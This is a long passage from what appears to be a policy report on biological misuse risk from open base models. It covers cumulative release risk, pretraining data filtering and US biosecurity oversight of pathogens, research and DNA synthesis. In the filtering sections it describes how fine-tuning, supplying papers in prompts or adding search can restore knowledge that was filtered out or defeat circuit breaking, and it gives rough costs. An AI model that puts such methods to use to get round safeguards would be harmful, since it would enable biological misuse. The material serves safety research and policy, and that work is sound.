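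The trial is also more than a year old. SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they outscored every expert on its written tests. Models have also become better at long tasks, and many people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Trials with beginners also leave out people who already have biological training. They need less help, but they are better at noticing mistakes and asking useful follow-up questions, so they may gain more from a good answer. This matters particularly for base models, because an organized group that can recruit someone to finish training a model may also be able to recruit a biologist. There is far less evidence about how much a model would help such a group than there is for beginners.

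### How small increases add up

Most of these developers justified their releases by comparing their model with others that people could already download. As the earlier example of five developers showed, each comparison can be accurate while the total risk keeps rising. OpenAI thought gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological ability to what open models already offered. When Meta later assessed its programming model, it used gpt-oss as one of the three models that represented the existing level of risk, so it did not have to count whatever gpt-oss had added.

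Random variation in test scores makes this harder to notice. Suppose the best open model scores c₀ on a biology test, and developers treat any new model within a margin of ε points as no more dangerous. After n releases,

highest possible score = c₀ + nε

Nothing in the rule ever stops the increase.

Tests that are too easy cause a similar problem. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, two of three prominent biology tests are now largely useless for telling strong models apart, because the models score close to the maximum. Two models that both score 95% may have very different practical abilities. A developer could then find no added risk only because scores can't rise much further.

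The choice of comparison also matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that developers use different baselines, including human performance and competitors' models. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still do not compare open models systematically with existing tools and closed models. A developer can usually find a baseline that makes its release look unremarkable. A comparison with the best closed models also ignores the monitoring and filters that make those models harder to misuse.

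The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that better defences could keep the added risk from new releases low as models improve. In biology, these defences might include faster vaccine development or better screening of DNA orders, though both take much longer to put in place than a new model takes to build.

A fixed limit would solve part of the problem. OpenAI used one when it tested whether gpt-oss could reach its High capability level, regardless of what other models could do. Its researchers recommend that developers consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase from a release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also periodically review whether the combined effect of past releases should change the limit for new ones. However, a limit depends on the quality of the tests used to apply it, and nobody has yet shown what score on a written test corresponds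 to real help in a laboratory.

Base models could raise the level of biological ability that new open models are compared with, without anyone having assessed the increase. A developer might release a base model with no biology tests, on the grounds that it is hard to use and no better than existing chatbots. If someone post-trained it a year later and it became the strongest open model in biology, the next developer would compare its model with that one. Any tests the original developer ran would have come too early to detect the change, and the person who post-trained the model might never have tested it.

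## Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Any protection in a published base model has to come from pretraining, because the developer hasn't trained the model to refuse harmful requests and can't monitor how people use it on their own machines. The protection researchers have studied most is removing hazardous documents from the training data, so that the model never learns what they contain.

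A program scores every document for hazardous content, the developer removes those that score above a threshold, and the model trains on the rest. A pretraining collection can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so scoring each one has to take little compute. A strict threshold removes more of the hazardous text but also more ordinary science. The developer has to choose the filter and threshold before pretraining starts, since the only sure way to filter later is to train the model again. For Trinity Large, that would mean another month of pretraining.

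### What filtering takes out of a model

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, reports the most detailed public test of the method. The team pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of more science-heavy mid-training data. They did no separate instruction tuning, so the results apply directly to base models.

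O'Brien and colleagues' filter began with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. The stronger version of the filter removed every flagged document. The weaker version did the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored nearly half of them. They replaced what they removed, so every model trained on the same amount of text. The weaker filter added less than 1% to the computing required.

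| | No filter | Weaker filter | Stronger filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents removed | 0% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Mid-training documents removed | 0% | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

WMDP-Bio is the test of potentially dangerous biological knowledge that Meta also used. A model can score 46% on it by always choosing the longest option, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the version with hidden options, the model never saw the four answers side by side, and the testers checked which one it rated most probable. Guessing would score about 25% on both versions.

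When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, their lead over guessing was 40% to 50% smaller than the unfiltered model's. Their general ability hardly changed. But the unfiltered model was weak, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it reached 50% on the full test. Meta's programming model scored 78% on the same test. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep a small model from learning dangerous knowledge, but much weaker evidence about a model that would otherwise answer most of the questions correctly.

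In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect from filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A medium-sized model's score on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its lead over random guessing. Its scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly.

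Chen and colleagues compared six ways of scoring documents. The most accurate gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of what counted as harmful, but running it over the whole collection would have cost too much, so they used a far smaller model that was nearly as accurate. When they combined the two models in a two-step filter, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, did not resemble real web pages closely enough. Accuracy on sample documents is therefore not enough to judge a filter, and a developer also has to train a model on the filtered data and test it.

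### Larger models and finer filters

Nobody seems to have repeated *Deep Ignorance* on a bigger language model. The largest study of 2026 appears to be *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which covered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap widened between how well filtered and unfiltered models predicted text on the subjects filtered out of the training data. The gap on other subjects stayed small.

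Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, saw the same trend in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried removing individual tokens as well as whole documents because a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English pages, which a document-level filter would probably have let through.

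Filtering out individual tokens reduced models' ability to predict medical text much more than removing whole documents did. The largest model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, it did as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams.

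A plausible reason for the trend is that an unfiltered model learns more about a subject as it grows, whereas a filtered one has little to learn from. But Trinity Large has 80 times as many parameters as the largest model Roland and colleagues trained. The models in these experiments were also too small to reason well, so the trend doesn't show what a strong model might work out for itself.

Roland and colleagues also offer an alternative to filtering. They add small removable parts to the network and let hazardous text train mainly those parts. After the part trained on virology is deleted, the model has about as little knowledge of virology as a filtered one. A developer could publish a base model without that part and keep the full version for laboratories it trusts. Anthropic collaborated on the work and writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not applied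 the method to any of its production models and may never do so.

### How much training undoes it

O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when a hazardous topic comes up. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it, but did not change the filtered models' scores.

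The 305 million tokens are only 0.06% of the models' pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat that amount as roughly what it takes to restore the lost ability, and estimate that it would cost under $100 for someone who already has the papers. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly do it for several thousand.

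They answer that the papers are harder to get than the computing power. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker could need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time to collect good training data. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort spent collecting such data relates to how much a model gains from it. If they are right about the cost, a filter protects mainly against people who don't know which documents matter.

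Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found much less resistance. They removed the most medical fifth of the text in a general collection and trained a model of about a billion parameters on the rest. The model then needed further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. That is about 16 articles at the average length of the papers O'Brien and colleagues used.

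Some of the gap between 100,000 and 305 million tokens probably comes from the use of different measures. A model gets better at predicting journal articles as soon as it picks up their style and vocabulary, but it needs the facts to answer exam questions. The models and subjects also differed. How much training a filter can withstand is therefore uncertain by a factor of thousands, and a developer that quotes only the larger figure would make its filter look more robust than the combined evidence suggests.

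Glarou and Jaggi also tested a way to strengthen the protection. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The billion-parameter model then needed 20 times more tokens than before to catch up, though this was still only about 2.1 million tokens, or about 340 articles. It lost little general ability. Their smallest model needed only three times as many tokens, so the method may become more useful as models get larger.

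### Supplying or inferring what is missing

Someone adapting a filtered model may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading a summary of a particular paper. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the summaries, but it failed when the testers also fine-tuned the models. None of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with summaries in the prompt.

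Filtering has a serious weakness because finished models increasingly search for information themselves. OpenAI says in its model card for gpt-oss that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data, according to Fortune (2025). Yet a version that OpenAI fine-tuned for biology and gave a browser still beat the expert baseline on one test. The filter may still have helped, but nobody outside the company can compare gpt-oss with an unfiltered version. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big companies could do this kind of filtering, "and who knows if they do it."

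Search can only find what someone has published, and a person without training may not recognize a good result. A search tool is therefore an imperfect substitute for knowledge in the weights, but a finisher can easily add one.

A capable model might also infer the missing facts. Thinking Machines suspects that this is hard in biology, where much of the knowledge consists of specific findings about conditions, materials and results, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out by reasoning. But the company calls this an open question and accepts that a model with strong general reasoning might reconstruct what the filter removed. O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, has written that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models improve, and that he worries companies are treating it as a robust solution.

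The experiments with artificial arithmetic suggested that later training may be able to build on even traces of a subject. A stricter filter leaves fewer traces, but it also removes more ordinary science. The blocklist for *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a mixed test set, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms included "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", which also appear in many harmless papers. Chen and colleagues found that when their filter was too aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. Anthropic says some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

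Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from training data has not reliably made models safer, and they suspect that filtering works better against harms that require precise knowledge. Almost any fluent model can write an abusive message, but a model learns the details of virology from a small share of its training documents. By the same reasoning, filtering would do little to prevent fraud. It would probably also work poorly against hacking, because much of that skill is ordinary programming.

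### Evo 2, a model of DNA

A second case is the genome model Evo 2, whose developers relied on filtering in a real release. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, to predict the next unit in a sequence, much as a base model predicts the next word. NVIDIA, which helped develop it, lists versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. The developers published the model without post-training, so it had not been trained to refuse requests.

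Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms including humans, other animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. When someone prompted the model for sequences of human viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews. The exclusion also made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. The filter seems to have worked as long as nobody retrained the model.

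Later research found that retraining can restore at least part of the missing ability. Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded kind of data improved some abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses. There was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody could tell how much ability the filter had removed or how much of it had returned.

Maiwald and colleagues filled this gap with a different kind of model, which predicts proteins. They trained versions of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left them about as good on others, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance at every size. This cost less than $80 in processor time for the largest model, but the cost rose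 with size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models.

Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, which is far from causing harm. Their result still counts against filtering in biological models. Someone restoring filtered knowledge to a language model has to find the right papers and judge which are good, but most of the data missing from a protein model is in public databases, already in a standard format.

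More hopefully, when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models became worse mostly on those families, and training on the other families did not make up for it. In these fairly small models, the ability depended on having the specific data. The researchers conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on who can get such data or the models themselves.

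### Which finishers filtering stops

Filtering can make two base models with the same general ability differ in risk. The difference depends heavily on who does the post-training, and it should be largest when they mean well. A company that turns a filtered base model into a general chatbot has no reason to train it on the hazardous papers that were removed, so the chatbot never learns what they contain. Someone who then spends a few hundred dollars stripping out the chatbot's refusals still has a model with gaps in its knowledge.

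The Wikipedia experiment supports this, although a company that trains its chatbot on a lot of medical or biological text might accidentally teach it some of what the filter removed. Filtering also needn't make the chatbot harder to control. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

A hostile finisher who knows machine learning but not biology faces a moderate obstacle. They can easily run the training but may not know which papers to use or whether the finished model's answers are right. Giving the model a search tool would solve part of this problem. For an organized group with a trained biologist and the relevant papers, the two base models are nearly equivalent, because the extra training adds almost nothing to the cost of finishing.

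In the earlier invented example, 400 people could use a finished model that took them from 60 points of ability to 70, which added 4,000 units of harm. If filtering keeps 380 of them at 60, while the 20 skilled finishers restore the missing knowledge and still reach 70, the release adds 20 × (70 − 60) = 200 units, 95% less than before. But if one of the 20 shares the restored model with the others, the harm returns to 4,000 units. Greenblatt's guess that removing virology data might cut the risk to a half or a third looks more realistic than a 95% fall.

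Filtering matters most for a base model that is much more capable than the unfiltered models already released. But such a model would probably also be the best at using documents that someone gives it and at working out what the filter removed. The published experiments tested language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much filtering would still protect against misuse of a much more capable model.

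## How biological oversight treats parts, precursors and weakened strains

Retraining a model on papers that its developer filtered out of its training data is roughly like making a weakened strain of a microbe virulent again. American law has a rule on restoring virulence, which is one of a larger set of rules for biological material that does little harm as it stands but could become dangerous. These rules differ widely in when control begins and who has to comply.

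The rules also differ in legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes a mixture of federal law, conditions attached to research grants, and self-governance by laboratories. Only the select agent programme had legally enforceable penalties. Select agents are listed pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer the government regulates. Most of the other rules did not cover privately funded research. Many of the rules were responses to particular events, which helps explain why they overlap in some places and leave gaps in others.

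### Select agents

Congress passed the law behind the present programme in 2002, the year after letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme. The rules on human disease are in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), which HHS has amended many times. The rules list 36 agents and toxins that threaten people, including Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and ricin, and eight more that threaten both people and animals.

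No one may possess, use or transfer anything on the list without a certificate of registration. The certificate covers particular agents and activities at one location and lasts at most three years. Before HHS issues it, the Attorney General assesses the security risk of the laboratory applying, its owners and the official responsible for compliance, though government agencies and public universities are exempt from part of this assessment.

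A list is easy to apply because a laboratory manager can check a freezer against it. It works less well for things that nobody has made yet, so a few entries describe a kind of organism instead of naming one. For example, the list includes certain laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19, but not the COVID-19 virus itself.

The rules also cover nucleic acids (DNA or RNA) that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and regulators control this material like the virus itself. Genes for the listed toxins are covered too, if they encode the toxic form and a cell or a test-tube system can use them to make it. Both rules depend on what the material can produce, but they apply only to physical molecules, so nobody has to register to keep a genetic sequence on a computer.

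Quantity matters only for toxins. A researcher who never holds more than 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, or 1,000 milligrams of ricin, does not have to register. The limit applies to everything under one person's control at any time, so splitting a stock between freezers makes no difference. Even below the limit, anyone who transfers a toxin must record the recipient and their legitimate need for it, and must report suspicious activity. HHS can inspect those records without notice.

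The regulation makes no such allowance for living agents or toxin genes. It gives no reason, but the likely one is that a weight limit does little to restrict material that its owner can copy. Toxin does not multiply, but bacteria do, and a working gene can direct the production of more toxin.

### Weakened and restored strains

Weakened strains, which scientists call attenuated, are fully controlled unless they are excluded. Vaccine research often uses these strains, which have lost much of their ability to cause disease. A laboratory that wants one excluded must apply in writing with scientific evidence, and HHS may grant the request if it decides that the strain does not pose a severe threat to public health and safety. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions*, officials consult specialists and review published studies as well as the applicant's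 information. They publish the list of excluded strains, so one successful application benefits every laboratory that works with that strain.

Regulators can also place a weakened strain under intermediate controls. Ordinary anthrax is in Tier 1, the group of agents with additional requirements, while the weakened Pasteur strain has its own entry on the list outside Tier 1.

If any manipulation restores or enhances the virulence of an excluded weakened strain, the resulting strain is subject to the rules again, whatever the researcher intended. Copies of the weakened strain in other laboratories remain excluded. Whoever now has the virulent strain is responsible for complying and needed to register beforehand, because possessing it without a certificate is illegal. The laboratory that supplied the weakened strain has no duty under this provision.

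This arrangement makes sense if restoring a weakened strain's virulence is difficult, or if most people able to do it would register. The regulation's criteria for exclusion do not include how easily a strain can be restored. The specialists whom HHS consults would almost certainly consider this when judging whether a strain is a severe threat, but the regulation does not require them to estimate it.

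A laboratory can exempt an inactivated agent from the rules only after a test confirms that nothing viable remains. It may develop its inactivation procedure on a substitute strain with equivalent properties, but if some strains of the agent are known to be more resistant to the procedure, it must also validate the procedure on those.

Most of the other exemptions keep the rules from disrupting medical care. A diagnostic laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample need not register if it secures the sample, reports the finding and transfers or destroys the material, usually within seven days. Licensed medicines and vaccines that contain listed material are exempt when used lawfully. In a public health emergency, HHS can exempt a laboratory for 30 days and extend the exemption once. The rules also exclude agents in their natural environment, such as those in infected wildlife.

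### Exports

Export controls are stricter about weakened strains. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of about forty countries and the European Union, agrees on common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment. It first met in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. The group has no enforcement power, so each member applies the lists through its own law. In the United States, the Commerce Department does this through its Commerce Control List, and the exporter has to get a licence.

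Both lists cover individual genes as well as larger genetic elements, such as whole genomes and plasmids (small loops of DNA), and genetically modified organisms that contain any of these. They cover any gene specific to a listed virus, but a gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus only if it is a significant hazard in itself or could create or increase an organism's ability to cause disease. They also cover genes for the listed toxins and their subunits.

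The American export control list covers pathogens in any quantity, including weakened strains. A laboratory can keep a strain that HHS has excluded from the select agent rules without registering, but it may still need a licence to send the strain abroad. The same is true of a toxin sample below the domestic limit. One possible justification is that American inspectors can act if someone in the United States restores a weakened strain's virulence, but they have no authority over laboratories in other countries.

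Vaccines fall under lighter controls. The Commerce Department also controls some technical information on producing listed agents, but its rules generally don't cover published information. A scientist may therefore need a licence to send a foreign colleague a gene whose sequence anyone can read in a journal.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no list of agents. Article I bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Quantity is therefore evidence of purpose, since a vaccine laboratory may need a few vials of a pathogen but would struggle to justify several hundred litres.

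The treaty names no agents, so its members don't have to amend it when someone creates a new one. At review conferences they have confirmed that the ban extends to the components of biological agents. A part that is harmless by itself can therefore fall under the ban if a government keeps it for a hostile purpose, while a fully virulent pathogen is allowed in reasonable amounts for a peaceful purpose.

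Violations of a test of purpose are hard to prove, because nobody can tell from a culture what its owner means to do with it and the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the convention and still ran a very large secret weapons programme.

The duty falls on governments, which must also prohibit such activities within their territory. American law makes it a crime to possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, and a separate crime to knowingly possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. The second offence is easier to prove because the circumstances can be enough, without proof of a planned attack.

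### Research and its foreseeable result

Policies on dual-use research, meaning research that could help people do harm as well as good, judge an experiment by its likely results. A scientist may start with an unremarkable virus and end with a much more dangerous one, and a rule that covered only the finished organism would not apply until that virus already existed.

The 2012 U.S. policy combined this idea with a list, covering seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents. In 2024 the government adopted a broader policy that also covered research reasonably expected to create, transfer or use pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The Congressional Research Service thought this might bring more research under review. The new policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House Office of Science and Technology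 Policy to revise or replace it within 120 days.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after that deadline. It drops the list of agents in favor of what it calls a risk-based approach, and it bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. To fall under the ban, research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of serious harm to society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The policy also counts the release of hazardous information as a possible harm.

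Harder cases fall into a second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research. An experiment has the potential for a bad outcome if experts would expect one "with a non-trivial likelihood". They needn't be confident that it will happen, but a highly unlikely outcome does not count just because it is technically possible. An agency may fund such work only after an independent board has reviewed it, and the researchers must modify the experiments so that the dangerous result does not occur.

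The policy sets no numerical threshold for "non-trivial", so two virologists could agree that an outcome has a 2% chance and still disagree about whether the experiment needs review. This vagueness is hard to avoid in a rule about future outcomes, but such a rule can cover agents that no list includes.

This test applies to some work earlier than the select agent rules do. If a scientist proposes an experiment that could well restore the virulence of an excluded strain, the research policy could require review of the proposal while the strain is still weak. The select agent rules would not apply until the strain was virulent again.

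The lead researcher must assess the project before applying for funding, attest to the result in writing and keep reassessing the work as it proceeds. The institution needs a review committee of at least five qualified members and an official who certifies each application. If an experiment changes so that it may meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the committee and the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to comply can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

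Researchers have an interest in finding their own projects harmless, so the independent board may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. At the maximum rate, if someone filed three false attestations, auditors would have about a 58% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.75³). The policy sets no minimum rate, so the real chance could be much lower.

The ban applies only to federally funded research. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must also look for potentially dangerous work funded by others and report it every year. The policy strongly encourages other institutions to do the same but does not require it. Emergency and national security projects can get a faster review, and the policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and other countermeasures. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign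 collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy's categories are broad and that stopping the work in them would weaken the response to future outbreaks.

Purely computational research is also outside the ban, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to have officials from several agencies monitor this area. American research policy thus knowingly leaves an intermediate step, the design on a computer, outside the ban.

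### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) found that rules written for a whole agent can leave its fragments uncontrolled. Synthesis screening is the main attempt to control genetic material piece by piece. Before making DNA to order, a company compares the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is.

Gene synthesis screening began in industry. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that gene synthesis could be misused. By the mid-2000s, private developers had written screening software, which gene synthesis companies used voluntarily. The paper describes much of what followed as a series of reactions by companies and the federal government.

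HHS published a draft of its first guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), to reduce the risk that people with ill intent would exploit commercial DNA synthesis. The final version, released in October 2010, was voluntary, applied only to double-stranded DNA, and left screening to the companies that sold the DNA.

HHS widened the guidance in October 2023. One reason was that modern laboratories can turn one kind of nucleic acid into another, such as RNA into DNA, so guidance that covered only one kind no longer made sense (Federal Register, 2023). This reasoning resembles the convertibility test in the select agent rules. Another reason was the spread of benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

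The revised guidance also covered more people, though its measures were still only recommendations. According to ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, sellers and resellers should verify the legitimacy of everyone who receives a "sequence of concern", a stretch of genetic material linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Everyone involved, including customers, should keep records of these transfers. Manufacturers of benchtop machines should check their customers and identify such sequences before the machine makes them.

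In April 2024, the US government made screening by suppliers a condition of federal life sciences grants. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, grant recipients would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance.

Regulating parts requires deciding which ones matter, which is difficult because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. Under the 2024 version of the framework, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers compared orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA. A match with a regulated organism did not count if an unregulated organism had the same sequence. Suppliers could also exempt matching sequences with no known role in causing disease or poisoning. Stricter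 requirements were due in October 2026, but before then the executive order of May 2025 gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

### What happened after Executive Order 14292

OSTP missed the order's deadlines for both policies. Some agencies acted without waiting for them. In July of that year, Kuiken (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reported that the National Institutes of Health had described how it would terminate or suspend funding for gain-of-function research, and that the Department of Agriculture had issued separate guidance. The old framework for synthesis screening was still awaiting replacement, and there was no new one to follow.

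In a report released on July 16, 2026, the Congressional Research Service said it could not determine whether OSTP had completed either revision (summarized in Legis1, 2026). It found that the select agent programme was still the only federal biosafety and biosecurity law of its kind, and that the rest of the system remained a patchwork of guidance and self-governance. The revised research policy is dated July 20, four days after the report. The revised screening policy did not come until November 5, 15 months past its deadline.

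By then, pressure was also coming from outside government. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives and scientists had signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept most people from obtaining biological weapons.

The November policy replaces the 2024 framework and, once fully in force, the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Its main change is verification. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will write standards and test screening services against them. The Department of Health and Human Services, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish a list of approved suppliers, and anyone spending federal life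 sciences money on synthetic nucleic acids or benchtop synthesis machines will have to buy from that list.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, describes the requirements for DNA suppliers in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more to a verified screener, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, so companies will no longer have to develop their own. NIST will also test suppliers and screeners with mock attacks.

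A separate rule requires new benchtop machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This puts the check at the point where a design is made into a molecule, instead of relying on a one-time decision about who may own the equipment.

The penalties are similar to those in the research policy. An institution can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements take effect in stages until October 2027, so nobody can yet judge how well they work.

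Specialists welcomed the policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays interviews from the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but does not require it. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

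The largest gap is that the policy binds only people who take federal research money, which leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The Congressional Research Service described the same gap in American biosafety rules generally. Many suppliers may screen all customers because running two systems is inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI, which favours legislation, adds that a future administration could revise the policy.

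Several bills in Congress would go further. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests. In the House, H.R. 10197 was introduced on August 31, 2026 and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). This Congress ends in early January, and NTI is aiming for a combined bill in the next one.

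### Britain and the European Union

In October 2024, the British government published voluntary screening guidance for companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids and for their customers, so it resembles the American guidance of 2023 more than the American policy of 2026. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal requirement for sellers. Unlike the American policy, this requirement would apply regardless of who funded the research.

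Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares these efforts with others in the United States and New Zealand. She argues that American requirements could spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers. The effect depends on how much of the market the requirements cover. The November policy would put little pressure on a foreign supplier that sells nothing to federally funded laboratories, but a law that applied to all American buyers would put more.

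### Five ways to handle an intermediate

Most of these frameworks combine several tests. The table shows how each would treat material that is not yet dangerous, with the American rules as they stood in early December 2026. A dash means the framework makes little or no use of that test.

| Framework | By list | By convertibility | By quantity | By purpose | By foreseeable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
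| Select agent rules | Named agents and toxins; weakened strains stay on the list until HHS excludes them | Nucleic acids that can produce infectious virus; excluded strains that regain virulence | Small amounts of toxin need no registration | Legitimate need, for transfers of small amounts of toxin | – |
| Export controls | Named agents, toxins and their genetic elements | Bacterial and fungal genes that could create or increase the ability to cause disease | No minimum; weakened strains also count | Considered in licensing decisions | – |
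| Biological Weapons Convention | – | Components count if the purpose is hostile | Amounts must fit a peaceful purpose | The main test | – |
| US research policy (July 2026) | – | – | – | Research that seeks a dangerous outcome | The main test: seven outcomes and serious harm to society |
| US synthesis screening (November 2026) | Sequences of concern, which NIST will maintain | – | Orders of at least 50 nucleotides, a limit on length and not on weight | Customer checks | – |

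## How AI laws and company policies treat unfinished models

European law seems to cover TrueBase because people in the European Union can download it, even though Arcee AI is an American company and saved the model when pretraining was less than two thirds done. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for base models. It regulates "general-purpose AI models", and a model qualifies based on what it can do and, in practice, how much computing went into training it.

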